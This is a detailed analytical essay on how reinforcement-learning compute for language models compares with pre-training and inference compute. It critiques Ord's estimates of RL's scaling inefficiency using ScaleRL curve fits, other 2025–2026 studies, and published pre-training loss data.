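Ord also tried to work out how RL compares with pre-training, in order to ask what it would take for RL to deliver another jump like those between successive GPT models. Each of the jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Neither OpenAI chart has a line for pre-training, so Ord went through inference in two steps:

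1. A 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute.
2. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so it would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute to match 1,000 times the inference.

Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more pre-training compute takes 1,000 times more inference compute or 1,000,000 times more RL compute, which Ord calls "breathtakingly inefficient scaling". Ord cites two sources for the step from pre-training to inference, but neither gives exactly that figure.

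In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing algorithm, on the board game Hex. AlphaZero searches ahead through possible moves, and a larger search uses more compute per move. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in search at the same playing strength. Two such increases therefore replace about a 225-fold (15 × 15) increase in search. Using 225 instead of 1,000 reduces the figure for RL from a million to about 50,000.

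Jones's result is also an odd choice here because AlphaZero learns entirely by playing against itself, so the training compute in the experiment was RL compute. Ten times as much RL compute was worth 15 times as much inference compute in that experiment, but about three times as much on the o1 chart. Ord's argument uses this RL experiment as a stand-in for pre-training and then applies a second penalty for RL.

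Hex differs from AIME problems in ways that would help RL. A game on the largest board Jones used can't last more than 81 moves, and the search during training stayed the same size, so a game never needed much more compute as the player improved. A player facing an equally strong copy of itself also wins about half the time, the rate at which each result gives the most information. These differences fit the argument about answer length. Hex is only one game, but it suggests that a shallow slope isn't inherent to RL.

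Ord's other source is a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reports their rule of thumb that one can save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute by increasing the other by "somewhat more than 1". They warned that techniques and fields vary too much to give a precise general figure. For searching through moves, and for pruning (removing weights a model can do without), the trade was about one for one. For repeated attempts, one order of magnitude of training compute was worth 1.45 orders of inference compute when checking the attempts takes a lot of resources, and three orders were worth six when checking takes few. They had no figure for chains of thought, the kind of inference Ord's essays are about. Most of the trades were possible only over one or two orders of magnitude.

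*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate that does use reasoning models. It groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens the best of each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. The figure was 1.6 million tokens at around 10²⁴ FLOP and 111,300 at around 10²⁵. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude and almost the same as Jones's figure.

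The table shows what each exchange rate implies for a 100-fold increase in pre-training, keeping Ord's two-to-one ratio for the second step.

| Source of the exchange rate | Inference worth 10 times the training | Inference worth 100 times the training | RL worth 100 times the pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, search or pruning | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14 times | 210 times | 43,000 times |
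| Jones | 15 times | 225 times | 51,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times | 630 times | 400,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, attempts with expensive checks | 28 times | 790 times | 630,000 times |
| Ord | 32 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, attempts with cheap checks | 100 times | 10,000 times | 100,000,000 times |

Ord's choice is towards the upper end of the range. Even the newer estimate is rough, because it compares models that come from different companies and had different amounts of RL. It also counts tokens rather than compute. A model with ten times the training is usually larger, and if each of its tokens took three times as much compute, the factor of 14 would shrink to less than five.

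The second step is also uncertain, because small misreadings of the o1 chart could put the ratio anywhere from 1.5 to 2.2. Combining those ratios with exchange rates between 1.16 and 1.5 orders of magnitude gives a range of 3,000 to 4 million times as much RL compute. The o3 chart covers a 10,000-fold increase, so most of that range lies beyond what anyone had plotted.

Making the comparison by way of inference also assumes that enough extra thinking could match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. GPT-4o's nearly flat curve on METR's tasks makes that doubtful.

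Jacob thought that the effect was real but that RL would turn out worse than pre-training "by a power of 1.5-2" rather than three. On his estimate, matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL, instead of a million times as much.

The reasoning is that RL started from such a small base that multiplying the compute was at first much cheaper than multiplying the number of good training problems. Companies therefore used a lot of compute to train on limited data, which encourages overfitting and flattens the curve. As RL runs become expensive, it makes sense to spend more on problems as well, which should restore some of the slope.

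That is plausible, but it was a guess, and better data would solve only part of the problem. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the number of steps, however good the training problems are. For the exponent to fall from 2 to 1.5, answer length would have to grow only with the square root of the number of steps, or the amount of feedback would have to grow with answer length.

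## Controlled training runs and the effect of the recipe

Jacob expected RL's slope to recover once companies trained on more and better problems. Testing that prediction requires changing one part of a training run at a time and publishing how much compute each run used. OpenAI did not do this for o1 or o3, but since late 2025 several groups have done it with smaller models. Their experiments compare recipes, the full sets of choices behind RL runs, including the algorithm, training problems, batch size and maximum answer length.

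### The ScaleRL curve

The largest of these studies, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), came from a group mostly at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The longer comparisons took 16,000 GPU-hours each, and one run took 100,000. In the standard set-up, 64 of the 80 chips only generated answers, while the other 16 updated the weights.

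They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times, and its average success rate gave one point on a chart. They then fitted this curve to the points:

*R* − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*Cmid*/*C*)^*B*)

- *C* is the RL compute used so far, and *R* is the success rate at that point.
- *R*₀ is the success rate before RL.
- *A* is the ceiling.
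- *Cmid* is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs around that midpoint.

The left side is the gain so far and *A* − *R*₀ is the largest gain possible, so the fraction on the right is the share of the gain already made. Call that share *f*. Rearranging gives

*f*/(1 − *f*) = (*C*/*Cmid*)^*B*,

so ten times the compute multiplies the odds on the left by 10^*B*. This is the same S-curve in log-odds as before, except that it runs from *R*₀ to *A* rather than from 0% to 100%.

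The S-curve predicts well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the remaining 50,000 hours followed the forecast towards a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same points gave a ceiling of 100%, which was clearly wrong. Most of the S-curve fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the problems, because the score rises quickly and less predictably in that period.

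### What raises the ceiling

Some recipes level off much lower than others. Numerical precision provides the most striking example. The software that writes the answers and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is sensitive to the mismatch. Using more precise 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

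Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. When they reversed those choices one at a time, most of the differences in ceiling disappeared. Going back to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model but still hurt a larger one. The choice of loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the weights, now mainly affected speed. ScaleRL uses a loss called CISPO, which limits how much any one token can count in an update. An older loss, DAPO, ignores some tokens whose probabilities have shifted too far. With the ceilings set equal, *B* was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO.

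*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) separates recipe choices that can move the ceiling (data, the quality of the checker and the space for reasoning) from those that mostly affect how fast a run approaches it (the loss, sampling and precision). ScaleRL's later experiments fit this fairly well. The first precision result doesn't, which suggests that a bad enough fault in any part of a recipe can look like a low ceiling.

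The table gives the fitted values for six curves. The last column, which depends only on *B*, shows the factor by which compute must grow for the model to go from 20% to 80% of its total gain.

| Run | *Cmid* (GPU-hours) | *B* | Ceiling *A* | Compute for the middle of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% | 4.2 times |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% | 4.3 times |
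| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% | 5.1 times |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% | 5.4 times |
| Mathematics and code, mathematics score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 59.5% | 3.9 times |
| Mathematics and code, code score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 61.5% | 13 times |

Repeated runs of the standard recipe suggest an error of about 2 points on each ceiling.

Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens made early progress much slower, but the model ended up performing better. It needed more than four times the compute to get halfway to its final performance. This matches Thinking Machines' experience with capped answers. Larger batches had a similar effect, so a short experiment would have led to the wrong setting in both cases.

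The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. That figure excludes Scout's pre-training. Scout also uses about 17 billion weights for each token, compared with the smaller model's 8 billion, so its higher compute per token offsets part of the reduction in RL compute.

The last two rows come from a single run on mixed problems. *B* was only about half as large for code as for mathematics, so progress in code was spread over a much wider range of compute. Even within one run, using one recipe, the subject of the test changed the steepness by as much as the difference Ord found between RL and inference.

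### Four times the compute or 10,000 times

At first sight ScaleRL looks like a refutation of Ord. From the rearranged equation, reaching a share *f* of the gain takes compute of

*C* = *Cmid* × (*f*/(1 − *f*))^(1/*B*).

The odds are 1/4 at 20% of the gain and 4 at 80%, so going from 20% to 80% of the gain takes 16^(1/*B*) times as much compute, which is 4 times when *B* is 2. Ord's rule of thumb is that RL takes 10,000 times as much compute to raise a score from 20% to 80%. If the floor is 0% and the ceiling 100%, that corresponds to a *B* of about 0.3, and Ord's figure of 100 times for inference corresponds to 0.6.

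But going from solving 20% of the problems to solving 80% is a much bigger jump than going from 20% to 80% of a model's own possible gain. Suppose the small model started at 30%. The standard recipe's ceiling is 61%, so the total gain would be 31 points, and the stretch from 20% to 80% of that gain would cover just under 19 of them. Gaining those points with 4.2 times the compute would be a slope of about 30 points per tenfold increase. That is about twice the slope on the o1 chart, a far smaller difference than comparing "4 times" with "10,000 times" suggests.

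The value of 0.3 also depends on the assumed floor and ceiling. If o1's curve ran from a floor of 25% to a ceiling of 80%, the same rise from 33% to 66% would give a *B* of about 0.6. Nobody outside OpenAI can fit those limits, because the o1 dots lie close to a straight line. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues from a simplified model of training that a straight line and an S-curve both describe RL closely over a limited range of compute. A straight stretch is therefore weak evidence of where the curve will level off.

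The most important difference is that each ScaleRL curve comes from training one model on one fixed set of problems. As training goes on, the model can learn from fewer of those problems. Khatri and colleagues removed problems once the model solved them on 90% of attempts, but they didn't add harder ones. With a *B* of 2, a 100-fold increase in compute centred on the midpoint takes a model from 1% to 99% of its total gain. Almost the whole S-curve would therefore fit on a chart as wide as o1's, but OpenAI's data points don't show that shape.

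Very little gain remains after the steep part of the curve. By 100,000 GPU-hours, the longest ScaleRL run had achieved about 98% of its possible gain. According to its fitted curve, another tenfold increase in compute would add less than 1.5 points.

A developer would change the problems, allow longer answers or start from a better model rather than spend ten times the compute on the same curve. Each change starts a new curve, and the o3 chart joins o1's training to o3's in this way. A line across several such runs can be much shallower than any of the curves it crosses. For example, the version of ScaleRL with longer answers needs 4.4 times the compute of the standard version to reach the midpoint of its curve, and its ceiling is 3.5 points higher. That is about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, although both curves are steep in the middle. The figure is rough because each ceiling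 has 2 points of error. Moving to the larger model does much better, raising the ceiling by 10 points while needing only 1.7 times the compute to reach the midpoint, but this again leaves out the extra pre-training.

Answer length may also explain some of ScaleRL's steepness. The standard recipe capped the model's thinking at 10,000 to 12,000 tokens, so the compute per answer couldn't keep growing. If lengthening answers during training flattens the curve, as the argument in Ord's exchange with Jacob implies, this recipe should largely have avoided this. The model had also trained on examples of long reasoning before RL began.

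### Has the slope improved since o1?

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI argued that the o1 and o3 charts probably understate what RL can do now. When OpenAI trained those models, RL was a small part of the total training cost, so the company had little reason to use the compute efficiently. Since then, developers have had time to improve their methods, especially by building better and more varied training tasks. Much of the extra RL has also gone into new subjects, so mathematics scores would not fully reflect it.

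Epoch AI illustrated the effect of the recipe with a figure from the ScaleRL paper that compares five recipes. By Epoch's reading, ScaleRL's slope is more than twice that of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Epoch cautioned that these runs are not directly comparable to o1's or o3's because they are far smaller.

Khatri and colleagues don't state this ratio, but a twofold difference is plausible. The slope in percentage points is proportional to *B* multiplied by the total gain, so a higher ceiling also makes the curve steeper. For a model that starts at 30%, raising the ceiling from 52% to 61% makes the curve 1.4 times as steep. Increasing *B* from 1.77 to 2.01 adds another 14%, making it 1.6 times as steep overall, and the two recipes also differ in other ways. However, the GRPO run became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers exceeded the length limit, and this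 instability accounts for some of the difference. OpenAI's RL for o1 evidently did not break down in this way, so there may have been less to fix.

The best evidence that a recipe can change an exponent comes from artificial reasoning tasks. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) measured how much RL compute a model needed to learn problems requiring *D* steps of reasoning, and found that it grew as *D*^γ. The exponent γ was 2.36 when training used only difficult problems and 1.33 with a curriculum. Learning problems ten times as deep would take about 230 times the compute without the curriculum and 21 times with it. On a chart of log depth against log compute, the curriculum makes the slope 1.8 times as steep. Changing the RL algorithm made less difference, with values of γ from 1.65 to 2.05.

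This supports Epoch AI's emphasis on tasks over algorithms. It is also the kind of improvement that is hardest to reconcile with Ord's argument, because a saving that grows with difficulty does more than shift the line to the left. But the baseline is training on difficult problems alone, which may be worse than anything a leading developer was doing in 2024.

If the RL slope has doubled since o1 and the inference slope has stayed the same, Ord's factor of two no longer holds. But better RL may teach a model to use long chains of thought more productively, which would make the inference slope steeper too. The ratio could then stay near two while both kinds of compute became more useful.

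A steeper slope doesn't necessarily undermine Ord's forecast either, because if the ceiling stays the same, a better recipe only reaches it sooner. ScaleRL's ceilings are fairly fixed for a given model and set of problems, so the prospects for RL depend mostly on whether developers can keep raising them. Research outside language models suggests that some ceilings come from the test. A set of 1,000 mathematics problems has a maximum score, so it can measure only so much improvement. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) instead rated RL agents on a version of the Elo scale used in chess, which has no maximum. The ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, closely enough to predict results at up to 100 times more compute.

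### A slope close to o1's

A second study of mathematics gives a much less flattering picture of RL than ScaleRL does. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights on about 50,000 problems, using GRPO. They measured the error rate *L*, the share of test problems a model got wrong, and found that it fell as a power of RL compute:

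log *L* = −*k* log *C* + constant, with *k* = *K*/(1 + *N*₀/*N*).

*N* is model size. Larger models learned faster, but the advantage shrank as size increased, and *k* approached a limit *K*. One set of fitted values for the base models was *K* = 0.135 and *N*₀ = 13.1 billion, which gives the following results.

| Model size | *k* | Errors removed by ten times the RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
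| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| Limit for very large models | 0.135 | 27% |

OpenAI's o1 started at a score of 33%, so it got 67% of the problems wrong. At the rate for the 72-billion-weight model, 100 times the RL compute would reduce that share to about 40%, for a score of 60%. The o1 chart shows 66%. The test problems are different and the models are unrelated, so the closeness may be partly luck, but the RL slope Ord read from OpenAI's chart is evidently not peculiar to that chart.

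Several things could explain why Tan and colleagues found a gentler slope than Khatri and colleagues. They limited answers to 4,096 tokens and used an older recipe. They also fitted a single straight line on logarithmic axes, although their own alternative analysis of the same stretch of training gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. They leave open whether better algorithms could change the result, but cite an earlier comparison that found only minor differences between algorithms. The base model made a noticeable difference. For the largest Llama 3 model, the fit implies that ten times as much RL removes about 16% of errors, against 21% for the comparable version of Qwen2.5.

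Tan and colleagues also tested Jacob's suggestion that companies were training on too little data. They kept the total amount of training the same but used fewer problems, repeated more often. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, while 100 caused overfitting. A shortage of problems can therefore flatten the curve, but only if developers repeat each one many times. Training on mathematics also barely improved scores on code or science and made some larger models worse at logic puzzles, which fits Ord's view that RL produces depth rather than breadth.

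### What the model learned before RL

Chess lets researchers study pre-training and RL together with little compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on the moves of human games, then on written-out analysis, and finally with RL on chess puzzles. They repeated the RL stage from 36 starting points that differed in model size and amount of pre-training.

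Most of the runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so the researchers measured a slope like Ord's, the gain in score for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The slope was steeper for models pre-trained on more games. Their fits imply that ten times as much pre-training data adds between 1.6 and 1.9 points to the RL slope. They found the same pattern in a smaller experiment, in which they pre-trained a 1-billion-weight language model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

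So the slope for RL varies from model to model. If the chess result holds at larger scales, a developer that improves its pre-training will get more out of each tenfold increase in RL, and a slope from o1 will be too low for its successors. The effect seems modest, and it weakened on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered.

Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of a training budget to spend on RL rose with the size of the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. Ord's suggested split of three parts pre-training to one part RL gives RL 25%, which happens to fall within that range. However, nearby splits did nearly as well, and results from models this small are weak evidence about the best split for a frontier developer.

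RL helped much less when the model had 16 attempts at each puzzle and needed only one success. For all but the smallest model, that score stayed nearly flat or fell slightly during RL, while more pre-training could still raise it. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never produced, but it also made the model more confident in wrong ones. The written analysis became broader but hardly any deeper, so the models still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

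### Spending a fixed RL budget

The amount of RL compute is itself a loose description of a run, because a developer can divide it in many ways. In *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), Cheng, Xie and colleagues break it down as

compute = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates.

One study used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find the best way to divide compute between attempts per problem and model updates at different budgets. With little compute, a few attempts per problem worked best because they left room for more updates. Those runs levelled off early, and with more compute, more attempts worked better. On problems that the model already solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number of attempts kept rising up to about 512, and even 2,048 did no better.

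This helps Epoch AI's case in one respect. With fixed settings, a training run's curve flattens sooner than it would if the developer adjusted the settings to the compute budget. If OpenAI kept the settings fixed while training o1, that could explain some of the shallow slope on its chart. But even the best curve eventually levelled off, as Cheng and colleagues expected for a fixed model and problem set. It levelled off sooner with 500 training problems instead of 6,000, and using 512 attempts per problem led to overfitting.

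Extra attempts on easy problems mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do, while on hard problems they helped it find rare correct solutions. The best number of attempts was smaller for hard problems, because many attempts at an unsolvable problem are wasted.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, asked a similar question about small Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion weights. They divided compute between writing answers, updating weights and grading. When a simple program graded the answers, training reward was highest with about 72% of the compute spent on updates. When a second language model graded each step of the reasoning, the best share was about 44%, partly because grading used a noticeable part of the compute.

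The choice of reward made little difference to final accuracy. The best runs under five kinds of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 test problems, where the standard error is about 2 points. The compute accounting is more useful here than the rankings, because it shows that two developers could report the same amount of RL compute while giving their models very different amounts of practice. Even a chart with fully labelled axes would therefore not fully explain the slope.

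### Measuring both slopes in one system

None of these language-model studies compares the slope for RL with the slope for longer thinking in the same model, which is the comparison in dispute. The "sampling compute" in *IsoCompute Playbook* is part of training. ScaleRL's comparison of answer lengths is between two separate training runs, so it can't show how much either model would gain from thinking longer after training.

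The chess study's scores for one attempt and for 16 are a partial substitute. RL raised the one-attempt score and left the 16-attempt score mostly unchanged, so the benefit of extra attempts shrank as training went on. In the earlier algebra, this makes the interaction term *d* negative for repeated attempts. The term is probably positive for longer chains of thought, since RL teaches a model to use them. A ratio measured for one kind of inference could therefore be badly wrong for the other.

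*TMAS* (2026) comes closer. It tests a 4-billion-weight model before RL and at several points up to step 190, each time with up to 20 rounds of inference, which gives scores for many combinations of training and inference. But the rounds are run by a system of cooperating agents, which uses compute differently from a single longer chain of thought. The training run is also very short, at 190 steps compared with 7,400 in the longest ScaleRL run.

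Jones measured the effects of both training compute and play-time compute in one system, in the Hex experiments, and found that training compute went further. Jones had expected play-time compute to go much further, because a search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. The same reasoning applies to a language model answering one question, and gives a general reason to expect that improving a single answer takes less compute through inference than through training, as Ord found for o1.

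A developer could test this directly in language models with existing methods. It could take a dozen saved checkpoints from one RL run, test each on the same problems at several reasoning lengths, and publish the training and inference compute. The results would show how performance scales with each kind of compute and how each slope depends on the other kind. They would also separate the effect of better reasoning from that of longer reasoning at every stage of training.

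## Developers' later curves and the record of later models

Leading developers rarely publish such complete experiments. Since o1 they have released scattered figures on RL compute, a few training curves and, in late 2026, measurements of the base models their products are built on. These data and the abilities of newer models allow a rough check of Ord's forecast that cheap RL scaling was nearly over.

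### How much RL compute developers have reported

DeepSeek-R1 is the best documented case, but two estimates of its RL compute differ by a factor of five. Epoch AI put it at about 20% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.75% of that pre-training compute. Their figure covers only R1-Zero, the RL-only version, but most of the gap comes from the different estimation methods.

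The 3.75% is a share of chip time (100,000 of about 2.7 million hours). Epoch AI's estimate came from Ege Erdil, who assumed the run generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million. That cost implies nearly the same price per FLOP as pre-training.

Both assumptions look wrong for R1-Zero, and the errors partly cancel. The run produced 5.3 million answers. If their average length started at 500 tokens and kept growing by about one token per step, as on DeepSeek's chart, the total was about 32 billion tokens, a sixtieth of Erdil's figure. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and generating a token and learning from it takes about eight operations per weight. The run therefore used roughly 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of the pre-training compute. It took 3.75% as much chip time as pre-training, so the chips did only about a twelfth as much arithmetic per hour during RL.

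Chip time is the better measure for forecasting budgets, because developers pay for chips by the hour. At $2 per chip-hour, R1-Zero's RL cost about $200,000.

The same problem affects Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Nvidia reported using 140,000 H100-hours for RL, which Epoch AI converted to about 10²³ FLOP by assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. If they ran as slowly as DeepSeek's seem to have, the true figure is about a tenth of that.

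In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

Six months later, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart suggesting that RL compute had caught up with pre-training compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL compute rose about tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, similar to the increase from o1 to o3. The chart is central to Ord's forecast, because a developer whose RL already takes half of all training compute can't multiply it by ten without a large increase in the total. But the chart shows only how much compute xAI used, not how performance changed with it, so it gives no slope. In October 2025, Ord thought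 that RL compute at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite caught up with pre-training compute.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that RL compute has not grown enormously since late 2025. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's disclosures. If that total includes RL, and if RL stood near 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2025, these models used at most about ten times as much RL compute. A hundredfold increase, the upper end of the range in Ord's preprint, would have taken RL to around 10²⁷ FLOP.

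However, spending may have grown faster than FLOP. At the price of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, $100 million buys about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If RL does a twelfth as much arithmetic per hour, the same money buys only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anthropic could therefore have reached the budgets Amodei described without coming near 10²⁶ FLOP. A large developer probably runs RL more efficiently than DeepSeek did in 2024, though.

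### Training curves published in 2026

Two technical reports from 2026 show scores rising during RL on large models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model that uses 35 billion weights for each token. The model's scores on mathematics and programming rose in a "log-linear" way over thousands of training steps, meaning they gained roughly the same amount each time training doubled. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME.

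This is good evidence that RL can keep working for a long time. It doesn't give a slope like Ord's, because Microsoft AI changed the recipe along the way, first limiting answers to 8,000 tokens and then repeatedly doubling the limit until it reached 128,000. If the answers grew as much as the limit did, they became 16 times as long. At Ord's inference slope of 30 points per tenfold increase, that alone could add up to 36 points. The growing answers would also make the line shallower if it were plotted against compute instead of steps.

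Microsoft AI also replaced the base model during RL training. Each time, it trained the newer base on about a million pieces of reasoning from the earlier run and then resumed RL. It used the same method to recover when a run collapsed. Its curve therefore joins several runs, as the o3 chart probably does, and some of the rise must come from better pre-training.

Microsoft AI collected more than 5 million problems in mathematics, science and engineering, about 100 times as many as Khatri and colleagues used in the ScaleRL experiments. It trained only on problems that the model currently solved on 10% to 80% of attempts. A result at those success rates carries between 0.47 and 1 bit of information by the earlier formula, so the model kept getting informative feedback as it improved. Jacob had expected companies to do something close to this once RL became expensive.

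The other report, *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), describes a programming model from Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, gave it more pre-training on code and then applied RL. It never trained on the same problem twice and used harder problems more often as training went on.

Cursor found that RL raised both Composer 2's average score and its best score out of several attempts, so the model apparently learned to solve new problems as well as becoming more reliable. In the chess experiments, the score for 16 attempts stayed nearly flat. The difference could come from the variety of Cursor's tasks or from its base model, which is thousands of times larger than the chess models.

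The table sets these curves beside the earlier ones.

| Curve | Horizontal axis | Test | Points per tenfold increase in RL compute | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | Steps, about 8,000 | AIME | Unknown | Grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens |
| OpenAI's o1 and o3, April 2025 | Relative compute, a 10,000-fold range | AIME | 15.5 | Unknown |
| ScaleRL, October 2025 | GPU-hours, up to 100,000 | Held-out mathematics problems | About 30 in the middle, under 1.5 at the end | Capped |
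| Cursor's Composer 2, March 2026 | Progress through RL | Programming tasks | Unknown | Penalised, but less strictly on long tasks |
| Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | Steps, several thousand | AIME and programming | Unknown | Cap raised from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens |

OpenAI's chart is still the only one here that gives a slope for a leading commercial model. The later curves show that RL kept improving models over long runs, but not whether each tenfold increase in RL compute improved them more or less than it improved o3.

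### Models that started from equally good bases

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that help separate pre-training from everything that comes after it. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the pre-training loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) did the same for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

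Pre-training loss measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.761 means about 47%. Developers measure the loss before RL begins, so two models with the same loss were roughly equally good starting points for RL.

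机器之心 also reports the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
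| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so their losses aren't comparable. Anthropic also tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at publicly available settings.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of this gain to RL, which is right in the sense that better pre-training can't explain it. But o1 and o3 write long chains of thought and GPT-4o does not, so the gain combines the RL boost with the inference boost. If the 22 points divided as Claude Sonnet 3.7's gains did on MATH level 5, RL would account for only 4 of them at equal output length. With the split from GPQA Diamond, it would account for 8.

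It is uncertain whether Sonnet 3.7 started from the same base model as Sonnet 3.6, but their losses in the Claude figures match to three decimal places, as one would expect if it did. Sonnet 3.6 also scored 2.9 points higher than Sonnet 3.5 at the same loss, so some post-training had already helped before Anthropic introduced its reasoning model.

GPT-4.5, which had better pre-training but no reasoning stage, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, while o1 gained 15.5 points from the same starting quality. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

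### When pre-training started improving again

That pattern ended in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, with a break in February. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

Ord suspects that the shape of this graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. The text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so a change in how much code went into pre-training could also have exaggerated the improvement. But Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, which makes it less likely that the shape is entirely an artefact.

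If the improvement is real, it weakens a premise of Ord's October 2025 essay. Ord wrote that pre-training scaling had stalled and that, with RL close to its limit, inference was the remaining way to turn more compute into better performance. OpenAI's data fit the claim about pre-training up to the end of 2025, but base models then improved quickly.

Later models may have improved for reasons other than more compute. McCandlish's figures suggest fairly modest training runs, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help settle the question. Ord's forecast concerned the gains from more compute, so better algorithms could have sustained progress even if the forecast was right.

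A given fall in loss does not seem to bring a fixed gain in capability, so subtracting the effect of pre-training from the recent gains does not show how much RL and longer thinking contributed. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would be worth about 50 points, but the actual gain was only 27. Taken literally, the calculation would give RL a negative contribution. 机器之心 reports that METR also found that capability scores had not accelerated nearly as much as the loss.

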